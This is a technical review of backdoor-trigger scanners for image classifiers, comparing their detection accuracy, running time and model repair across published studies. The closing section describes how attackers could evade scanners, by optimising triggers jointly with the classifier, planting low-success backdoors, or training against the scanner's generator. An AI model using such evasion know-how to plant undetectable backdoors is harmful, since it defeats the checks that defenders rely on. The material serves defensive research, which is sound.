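The distribution couldn't represent many sets of triggers anyway, because it covers each pixel independently. Suppose a white square works in either the left or the right corner. Covering each pixel in both corners with probability 0.5 would usually produce two half-filled squares, not one complete square in a random corner.

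Dong and colleagues found that one-pixel triggers often worked at many positions besides the planted one, so the backdoored models had a set of working triggers. B3D returned one of them. When they planted two triggers for the same class, B3D detected the backdoor but recovered only one trigger.

### AEVA: using only the predicted label

Some services return a label without any probabilities. Most small changes to an image then leave the output exactly the same, so random noise reveals nothing about the gradient. AEVA solves this by first moving the image close to the boundary of the class under test:

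1. Blend an image from another class with one from the class under test until the label is about to change.
2. Add 200 small random perturbations, and score each one +1 if the classifier outputs the class under test and −1 if it doesn't.
3. Subtract the average score, then use the results to weight the perturbations and estimate the gradient.
4. Repeat this to find a change that sends the image to the class under test while keeping the total change small.

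The resulting adversarial map shows how much each pixel has to change. For an infected class, the change should be concentrated where the trigger goes, giving the map a sharp peak. Guo and colleagues prove versions of this for linear models and a simple kind of kernel model, but for deep networks the evidence is experimental.

One map isn't enough, because in Guo and colleagues' example, 47% of the peaks for infected classes were no higher than the highest peak for a clean class. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak over many images. If the peaks were independent, the chance that none of six images would stand out would be 0.47⁶, or about 1%. The real chance could be higher, since images of the same class may fail for the same reason. AEVA adds up the highest peaks from the different source classes and applies the MAD outlier test with a cutoff of 4. Guo and colleagues chose this cutoff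 using models they knew to be clean or infected.

AEVA was tested on 240 infected and 240 clean models for each of three datasets. It correctly classified 91.7% of the infected and 95.4% of the clean models on CIFAR-10, and slightly more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. A result for an infected model counted as correct only if AEVA identified the right target class and no others. It failed for triggers larger than about 14 × 14 pixels on Tiny ImageNet's 64 × 64 images, because a larger trigger spreads the change over more pixels.

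Using so little of the output requires more data and many more queries. At 40 images per class, Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes require 8,000 clean images. For the 43 traffic-sign classes, testing every target against 40 images from each of the other classes requires 72,240 maps. One gradient estimate per map takes 14.4 million queries in total, and each map needs several estimates.

### Testing triggers without estimating a gradient

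DeBackdoor starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small change, such as moving a patch or altering a pixel. It keeps any change that improves the trigger and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse, though less often as the search goes on. This method, called simulated annealing, is less likely than a purely greedy search to get stuck on a mediocre trigger.

The attack success rate itself is a poor guide for small changes, because it stays the same until some image switches class. Popovic and colleagues use a smooth version:

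cASR = average over *x* of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(*x*)))

δ(*x*) is the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The paper describes the scores as probabilities and sets λ to 0.6, which would keep the cASR below 0.65, but it reports values above 0.99. The implementation presumably uses raw scores, for which a δ(*x*) of 5 gives a cASR of 0.95. A black-box defender can still compute the cASR from probabilities, because differences between their logarithms equal differences between the raw scores.

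They found that 32 clean images and 10,000 steps were enough. This takes 320,000 queries per class if the program stores the current trigger's score. The search took about a minute or less per class on one graphics processor.

The defender has to specify the kinds of trigger to search for, such as patches, blended patterns or warps. This makes some otherwise difficult attacks easy to detect. WaNet's warp depends on a small grid of shifts, so DeBackdoor searches over at most 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 numbers instead of thousands of pixels. It separated WaNet models from clean ones perfectly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. B3D did so only on MNIST, and AEVA did little better than chance. However, DeBackdoor took its range of grid sizes from the WaNet paper, and an attack that fits none of the specified kinds of trigger could escape detection.

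Perfect separation between backdoored and clean models also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because the verdict depends on the cutoff. Popovic and colleagues use a standard cASR cutoff of 95%. CIFAR-10 models backdoored with LIRA, an attack that uses a trained network to add faint noise to each image, averaged 75.0%, while clean ones averaged 15.8%. A cutoff between those values could work well, but at 95% many of the backdoored models would pass as clean.

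Zhang and colleagues' adaptive method scans without optimizing triggers. They studied models with known polygon triggers and found that size and colour mattered much more than shape or rotation. Their scanner therefore tries coloured squares at four positions in nine sizes, and reports a backdoor if enough of them make the classifier predict a wrong class with high confidence. If not, it tries five Instagram-style photo filters.

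A single random colour exposed 54.14% of the poisoned models. If each colour had the same independent chance of exposing a model, four would expose about 96% (1 − 0.4586⁴). Zhang and colleagues chose four because more colours added too many false alarms. On 288 models from TrojAI's Round 3, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90, about the same as a white-box scanner, but its thresholds were set using labelled models from the same benchmark.

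Zhang and colleagues criticize DeepInspect's running time but give no measurements to support the criticism. Their own method averaged about 22 minutes per model on the TrojAI test.

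## How generative scanners compare with single-trigger optimization

Most comparisons between generative scanners and single-trigger optimization come from teams that built a generative scanner and used Neural Cleanse as the baseline. A generative scanner can outperform Neural Cleanse for reasons that have little to do with producing many triggers, such as scoring triggers differently or working better with poor data.

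### DeepInspect on reconstructed images

Chen and colleagues ran DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse on reconstructed images of traffic signs, and DeepInspect detected white square triggers of three sizes that Neural Cleanse missed. The two scanners performed comparably when both had clean data.

DeepInspect therefore seems to do better in this test because it works better with poor images. One possible reason is its size penalty, which stops applying once a trigger is small enough. Neural Cleanse keeps removing pixels as long as the available images still switch class, so it may end up with a pattern that only fits a few odd reconstructions. If so, a single-trigger search could get the same benefit by adopting DeepInspect's penalty.

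The gap was wider for digit classifiers in which one trigger led to several target classes. DeepInspect missed only the model with seven targets, but Neural Cleanse also missed those with three and five. During training, each image with the trigger got a label drawn at random from the targets, and Chen and colleagues counted any of those labels as a success. With three targets, the planted trigger may therefore send only about a third of the images to each one. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that sends more than 99% of images to a single class, and DeepInspect aims for 95%. The planted trigger would meet neither threshold, so it is unclear why DeepInspect did better.

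### Large and faint triggers

Zhu and colleagues compared GangSweep with Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models whose trigger was the Firefox logo. In one series, they enlarged a logo in the corner of the image. In another, they spread the logo over the whole image and made it more and more transparent. The table gives the anomaly indices, with a cutoff of 2 for both methods.

| Trigger | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse |
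|---|---|---|
| Corner logo, 4 × 4 | 8.66 | 2.56 |
| Corner logo, 8 × 8 | 5.91 | 2.21 |
| Corner logo, 12 × 12 | 8.47 | 1.8 (missed) |
| Corner logo, 16 × 16 | 2.55 | 1.6 (missed) |
| Full-image logo, transparency 0.1 | 8.47 | 5.47 |
| Full-image logo, transparency 0.2 | 6.75 | 3.06 (also flagged a clean class) |
| Full-image logo, transparency 0.4 | 3.35 | 1.8 (missed) |
| Full-image logo, transparency 0.6 | 2.10 | 1.6 (missed) |

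GangSweep found the target class all eight times, though only narrowly for the most transparent logo. Zhu and colleagues write that Neural Cleanse succeeded only at a transparency of 0.1, but their table shows that it also found the right class at 0.2, along with a wrong one.

Other tests confirm that Neural Cleanse is less reliable on large triggers, although the size at which it fails varies. Wang and colleagues could still detect a 14 × 14 pixel square on traffic signs. *Confidence Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022), by a different team, reports that Neural Cleanse detected squares of up to 10 × 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and missed all those of 13 × 13 or larger.

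GangSweep's advantage here probably comes from its score, which measures how strongly the classifier reacts to a trigger and doesn't directly depend on the trigger's size. One could score Neural Cleanse's patterns the same way, but Zhu and colleagues don't report trying it.

Comparing the classifier's reactions to each class's trigger might not work as well with Neural Cleanse, because it searches for a highly successful pattern for every class. In tests on customized CLIP models, *CLIP-Inspector* found that Neural Cleanse's patterns worked more than 99% of the time for both clean and backdoored models. Average mask size did differ, at 9,875 for clean models and between 575 and 4,896 for backdoored ones, depending on the attack. Mask size therefore provides most of the information Neural Cleanse can use to detect a backdoor. GangSweep's loss stops rewarding confidence once the target class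 is ahead, which leaves more room for the classifier's reaction to differ between classes.

### DISTIL on BackdoorBench

Mirzaei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing DISTIL against eleven other scanners. One of their benchmarks was BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences, from which they took eleven attacks on three datasets. DISTIL generated its triggers without any images, while the other scanners could use 1% of the clean data. The table shows the accuracy of four of the scanners on CIFAR-10 models, and the last row averages all 33 combinations of attack and dataset.

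| Attack | Neural Cleanse | SmoothInv | BTI-DBF | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 76.4% | 86.3% | 84.0% | 94.9% |
| TrojanNN | 52.5% | 63.0% | 83.7% | 86.1% |
| Input-aware | 58.1% | 69.7% | 79.2% | 93.2% |
| WaNet | 63.7% | 68.9% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Label-consistent | 62.8% | 74.4% | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Average of all 33 | 58.8% | 74.2% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

DISTIL had the best score in 25 of the 33 combinations. BTI-DBF beat it on WaNet for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and on all three datasets for the label-consistent attack, which poisons images without changing their labels.

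BTI-DBF trains a generator that alters each image, so it is not a single-trigger method. A separate step guides the generator by working out which of the network's features matter for ordinary images. Its lead on WaNet makes sense, because a generator that sees the image can imitate a warp, whereas DISTIL adds the same pattern to every image. Zheng and colleagues' U-Net scanner also did much better than Neural Cleanse on WaNet. But DISTIL beat BTI-DBF by 14 points on the input-aware attack, where the trigger varies even more from image to image, so a scanner can evidently detect a trigger without matching its form.

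SmoothInv has no generator in its standard form, yet its average was about 15 points higher than Neural Cleanse's, which is half of DISTIL's lead over Neural Cleanse. *TRODO*, a scanner that doesn't reconstruct triggers, averaged 78.6%. A scanner can therefore close much of the gap between Neural Cleanse and newer scanners without modelling a distribution of triggers.

### A single-trigger method that beats DISTIL

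The results were closer on TrojAI, where it is unclear whether the scores are accuracies or AUROCs.

| Round | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1 | 91.3 | 83.1 |
| 1 | 72.1 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
| 2 | 63.0 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 61.4 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| 4 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 84.6 |
| 11 | 52.9 | 61.7 | 80.4 |
| Average | 63.9 | 80.1 | 81.5 |

K-Arm searches for a single trigger by gradient descent, like Neural Cleanse, but spends more of its steps on the classes that look most promising. It beat DISTIL in three of the six rounds. Without Round 11, its average would also be higher than DISTIL's, 83.8 against 81.7.

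TrojAI's triggers are mostly patches, which suits K-Arm. On BackdoorBench, where many triggers are faint or spread over the whole image, K-Arm averaged only 61.9%. In TrojAI's Round 11, with up to 130 classes and four triggers per model, K-Arm's score was almost 18 points lower than in Round 4, while DISTIL's was four points lower. Testing every pair of classes explains little of DISTIL's lead in Round 11, because Fast DISTIL tests only one source class per target and still scored 75.6.

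On this benchmark, nearly all of DISTIL's improvement over Neural Cleanse came from its pretrained diffusion model. Without that model, the pixel search with clean images averaged 65.9, only two points more than Neural Cleanse, so changing the objective and the score did little by itself. The same version with the diffusion model averaged 83.7. Variety among triggers can't explain the improvement, since DISTIL keeps one trigger per pair of classes.

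The pixel search may have been a weak baseline, though. K-Arm also searches over pixels and reached 80.1 without a diffusion model. A diffusion model probably adds much less than 18 points to a well-tuned search, at least for patches.

Weak baselines are a bigger concern for object detectors. DISTIL's 63.7% was 9.4 points above the next best scanner's score, but most of the scanners it was compared with were built for classifiers. Reese and colleagues report that a team from Purdue University used trigger inversion to reach AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93 in two TrojAI rounds on object detectors. Those rounds may have been easier than the one Mirzaei and colleagues used, but the results suggest that a specialized search can do far better than DISTIL's baselines.

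DISTIL is clearly better than Neural Cleanse at identifying the attacker's target class. On traffic-sign models, it picked the right class 73% of the time on average over eleven attacks, compared with 42% for Neural Cleanse and 65% for BTI-DBF. The per-attack figures are all multiples of 5%, as expected with 20 models per attack, so testing a few more models could noticeably shrink or widen DISTIL's lead over BTI-DBF.

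### Independent tests

Pang and colleagues tested DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse on the same models. DeepInspect's anomaly index stayed below 1 for every attack, while Neural Cleanse's averaged more than 2 for six of the eight attacks, including 3.08 for BadNets and 2.69 for TrojanNN. This reverses the result that Chen and colleagues reported.

The training settings may explain part of the reversal. Pang and colleagues trained DeepInspect's generator for 20 epochs per class on a tenth of the data, equivalent to two passes over the full dataset. They gave Neural Cleanse ten epochs per class and list no such reduction in its data. A generator has many more parameters than a single mask and pattern, so it may have had too little training.

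They also compared the recovered triggers with the planted ones using Jaccard similarity, the number of pixels that both masks cover divided by the number that at least one covers. For BadNets, the similarity was 0.55 for Neural Cleanse and 0.25 for DeepInspect. The planted trigger covered nine pixels, and the recovered masks had average L1 norms of 4.98 for Neural Cleanse and 9.65 for DeepInspect, so DeepInspect's masks were closer in size but further off in position. Across the seven attacks with a fixed trigger position, Neural Cleanse had the higher overlap for four and DeepInspect for two, and they tied on one.

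Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, tested GangSweep, MESA and Neural Cleanse as baselines for their own scanner. They had an interest in beating all three, but no obvious reason to favour one over another. The table gives the share of infected classes each method found, followed by how often images with its recovered trigger were misclassified. In the models with two patches, each patch had its own target class. The stripes covered the whole image, and the coloured square overlapped facial features.

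| Task and trigger | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse | MESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one patch | 99% found, 99% effective | 99%, 81% | 38%, 62% |
| Digits, stripes | 78%, 6% | 11%, 30% | 50%, 17% |
| Digits, two patches | 78%, 99% | 89%, 69% | 88%, 13% |
| Traffic signs, one patch | 80%, 91% | 70%, 71% | 19%, 88% |
| Traffic signs, stripes | 81%, 81% | 10%, 8% | 19%, 74% |
| Faces, coloured square | 56%, 97% | 95%, 99% | 50%, 75% |
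| Faces, a smile | 62%, 83% | 72%, 99% | 60%, 83% |

GangSweep's biggest lead over Neural Cleanse was on traffic signs with stripes, where it found 81% of the infected classes and Neural Cleanse found 10%. This fits the evidence from large and transparent logos. On digits with stripes, however, GangSweep's overall accuracy was only 53%, so it must have flagged many clean classes as well, and the triggers it recovered rarely worked. Neural Cleanse found more of the infected classes than GangSweep did on both face tasks and on digits with two patches.

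Overall accuracy can be high even when a scanner misses most infected classes. On traffic signs with stripes, Neural Cleanse had an accuracy of 95% but found only 10% of the infected classes. If one of 43 classes is infected, a scanner that never flags anything labels 97.7% of the classes correctly.

MESA did worst in most rows. It needs the trigger's approximate size and produces patches, so it was unlikely to reproduce stripes or a smile. Its results for a single patch are more damaging, because Qiao and colleagues designed it for patches. These results add to the evidence that MESA's near-perfect detection on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over easily to other settings.

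### Running time

Chen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse was faster for a few classes and DeepInspect was faster for many. This is as expected, since Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class, while DeepInspect trains one generator for all of them. The table also includes timings for GangSweep and MESA.

| Test by | Scanner | Task | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | DeepInspect | Digits | 10 | Neural Cleanse 1.7 times faster |
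| Chen and colleagues | DeepInspect | Traffic signs | 43 | Neural Cleanse 1.2 times faster |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepInspect | ResNet-18 | 1,000 | DeepInspect 5.3 times faster |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepInspect | VGGFace | 2,622 | DeepInspect 9.7 times faster |
| Zhu and colleagues | GangSweep | CIFAR-10 | 10 | Neural Cleanse 1.4 times faster |
| Zhu and colleagues | GangSweep | VGGFace | 2,622 | GangSweep 8.3 times faster |
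| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | GangSweep | Digits | 10 | GangSweep 1.7 times faster |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | GangSweep | Traffic signs | 43 | GangSweep 6.2 times faster |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | GangSweep | Faces | 83 | GangSweep 4.4 times faster |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | MESA | Digits | 10 | Neural Cleanse 6.9 times faster |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | MESA | Traffic signs | 43 | Neural Cleanse 5.7 times faster |
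| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | MESA | Faces | 83 | Neural Cleanse 13.3 times faster |

The number of classes doesn't fully explain DeepInspect's results, because its two largest tasks also had much larger images, for which it used the auto-encoder. Chen and colleagues say Neural Cleanse can't use the auto-encoder in the same way because it recovers the mask and pattern separately.

GangSweep trains a separate generator for each class, so the number of classes shouldn't much affect how it compares with single-trigger optimization. Its speed advantage on VGGFace must come from needing less time per class. Zhu and colleagues report that fewer than 15 epochs were enough, since the masks don't need fine detail. The size of the classifier probably matters too. Each training step runs both the generator and the classifier, so the generator adds a lot to the time per step when the classifier is small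 but little when it is as large as VGG-16, where the method that needs fewer steps is faster.

GangSweep took 913 seconds to scan the ten classes of CIFAR-10, compared with 653 for Neural Cleanse. At the same 91 seconds per class, GangSweep would take about 66 hours to scan a face classifier with 2,622 classes, and probably longer if the images were larger.

Timings for small tasks are inconsistent. With ten classes, Zhu and colleagues found GangSweep slower than Neural Cleanse, while Sun, Zhang and colleagues found it faster. Chen and colleagues found DeepInspect slower than Neural Cleanse with ten classes, but Pang and colleagues later measured 410 seconds for DeepInspect and 1,800 for Neural Cleanse in tests that mainly used ten-class models. Neural Cleanse may have processed five times as much data in those tests, which is close to the 4.4-fold difference in time. DeepInspect may therefore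 have been faster because it processed less data, which may also explain its poor detection.

DISTIL's running time grows fastest with the number of classes, because it runs the diffusion model for every ordered pair of classes. Mirzaei and colleagues measured 0.06 hours per model for the five classes of Round 0 and 14.4 hours for Round 11, on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 216 models in Round 11's test set would take about 130 days. Fast DISTIL needs 0.2 hours per model, or less than two days for all 216. Mirzaei and colleagues give no timings for Neural Cleanse or K-Arm on the same hardware, so it is hard to judge how much extra computing time DISTIL's lead in Round 11 requires.

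### Repair

After DeepInspect repaired models without clean data, the planted triggers still worked 7.4% to 9.7% of the time, and accuracy on clean images changed by no more than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues didn't repair the same models with Neural Cleanse's triggers for comparison.

Zhu and colleagues used clean images and retrained for three epochs:

| Model | Attack success before | After | Accuracy before | After |
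|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | 0.24% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| GTSRB | 98.9% | 0.15% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 0.44% | 82.5% | 91.4% |
| VGGFace | 97.1% | 5.60% | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet subset | 76.8% | 9.60% | 96.1% | 98.0% |

The rise in accuracy is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, the repaired model was almost eight percentage points more accurate than a model that had never had a backdoor, which scored 83.5%. Zhu and colleagues list 2,622 test images for VGGFace and 1,000 for the ImageNet subset, and they fine-tuned those two models on validation sets of the same sizes, so they may have tested the repaired models on the images used for fine-tuning. That would inflate the accuracy and could also make the attack success rates look better.

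They also repaired CIFAR-10 models with Neural Cleanse. They tried the standard backdoor and attacks that randomly shrank some images by 20% or flipped them horizontally, so that the trigger appeared in more than one place. The table gives the attack success rates after repair.

| Attack | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.44% | 7.80% |
| Some images shrunk | 1.60% | 18.8% |
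| Some images flipped | 0.60% | 74.9% |

Flipping an image moves a square from the bottom right corner to the bottom left. If Neural Cleanse recovers the trigger in only one corner, retraining leaves the other intact, which would explain the 74.9%. GangSweep's masks can cover both corners. The generator seems to help in this case, which a single search handles badly, although its L2 penalty may account for part of the improvement.

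A defender could also search again after the first repair. Wang and colleagues needed three rounds to remove nine triggers in different positions. Zhu and colleagues don't report giving Neural Cleanse more than one round, so their result shows that one round isn't enough but doesn't show that a generator is necessary. MESA's repair experiment, in which sampling many triggers clearly beat using one, also leaves open whether repeated single-trigger searches would be enough.

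Mirzaei and colleagues used triggers from DISTIL, BTI-DBF and Neural Cleanse to repair CIFAR-10 classifiers backdoored by ten different attacks. The average attack success rate fell to 8.6% with DISTIL's triggers, 10.5% with BTI-DBF's and 25.5% with Neural Cleanse's. Much of the gap between DISTIL and Neural Cleanse comes from BPP, an attack that slightly coarsens an image's colours. Its success rate was still 97.6% after repair with Neural Cleanse's triggers, but 9.0% with DISTIL's. For BadNets, the two methods were nearly equal, at 8.6% and 9.5%. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.1% to 88.0% with DISTIL's triggers and to 85.7% with Neural Cleanse's.

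The variety of DISTIL's triggers may have contributed to this result, even though it has little effect on whether DISTIL flags a model. DISTIL produces a separate trigger for each source class, so a ten-class model can have up to nine for the same target, while Neural Cleanse produces one per target. Repairing a model with only one of DISTIL's triggers would show how much the others add.

Low success rates after repair are also less impressive than they seem. Sun, Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work in which retraining with random images as triggers reduced the success rate to below 30% once the defender knew the target class. Random triggers would therefore be a useful baseline, but neither GangSweep's nor DISTIL's repair experiments include them.

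Retraining can also create new weaknesses. Pang and colleagues retrained a ten-class model to remove its backdoor, using the trigger that Neural Cleanse had found, and Neural Cleanse then no longer flagged the model. They scanned it again with *ABS*, which searches for individual neurons that strongly push the output toward one class. For each of the ten classes, ABS found a small patch that made the model predict that class about 94% of the time. Before the retraining, only the target class had such a patch.

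Using the planted trigger for the repair had the same result, so a more accurate reconstruction wouldn't have prevented it. The experiments didn't include retraining with a varied set of triggers, which might work better because the model can't adapt to one particular pattern. Until someone tests this, it seems unwise to check a repaired model only with the scanner that supplied the triggers.

### Attackers who prepare for the scan

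An attacker who expects a scan can try to plant a backdoor that the scanner will score as normal. Pang and colleagues tested an attack that optimizes the trigger and the classifier together, which keeps the changes to the classifier small. Its average anomaly index was 1.66 with Neural Cleanse and 0.26 with DeepInspect, so both would usually miss it at a cutoff of 2. But DeepInspect also missed all the simpler attacks in that test, so its low score is weak evidence that this attack is especially hard to detect.

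Pang and colleagues then adapted the attack to four defences, which did not include Neural Cleanse or DeepInspect. The adapted attack evaded those four much more often than the unadapted version did, particularly with larger triggers, and the researchers conclude that attackers could potentially evade most existing defences. However, a version adapted to STRIP, which checks incoming images for triggers, became easier for ABS to detect, so combining scanners that look for different signs may be safer than relying on one.

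Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could evade DeepInspect by choosing source and target classes so that the change needed to reach the target is no smaller than for other classes. They expect this to make the attack less effective, but they don't test it.

A newer attack strategy deliberately makes the backdoor less reliable, since an attacker who can try many times may not need a trigger that works on nearly every image. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse couldn't distinguish backdoored models with a low attack success rate from clean ones, because the target class no longer had an abnormally small pattern.

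Generative scanners could also miss backdoors whose triggers have low success rates. GangSweep requires masks that work on more than 90% of other images, and both MESA and DISTIL look for triggers with high success rates. These scanners could still detect a weak backdoor if they found a stronger trigger than the planted one, as Qiao and colleagues' searches often did. *Low-ASR Backdoors* tested four defences that it describes as representative, including Neural Cleanse and DeBackdoor, but none that trains or steers a trigger generator.

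An attacker who controls training could run the scanner's generator during it and adjust the classifier until the target class scores like the others. This would take a lot of compute for DISTIL, but much less for DeepInspect, whose single generator covers every class. There don't seem to be any published tests of this attack on these scanners.
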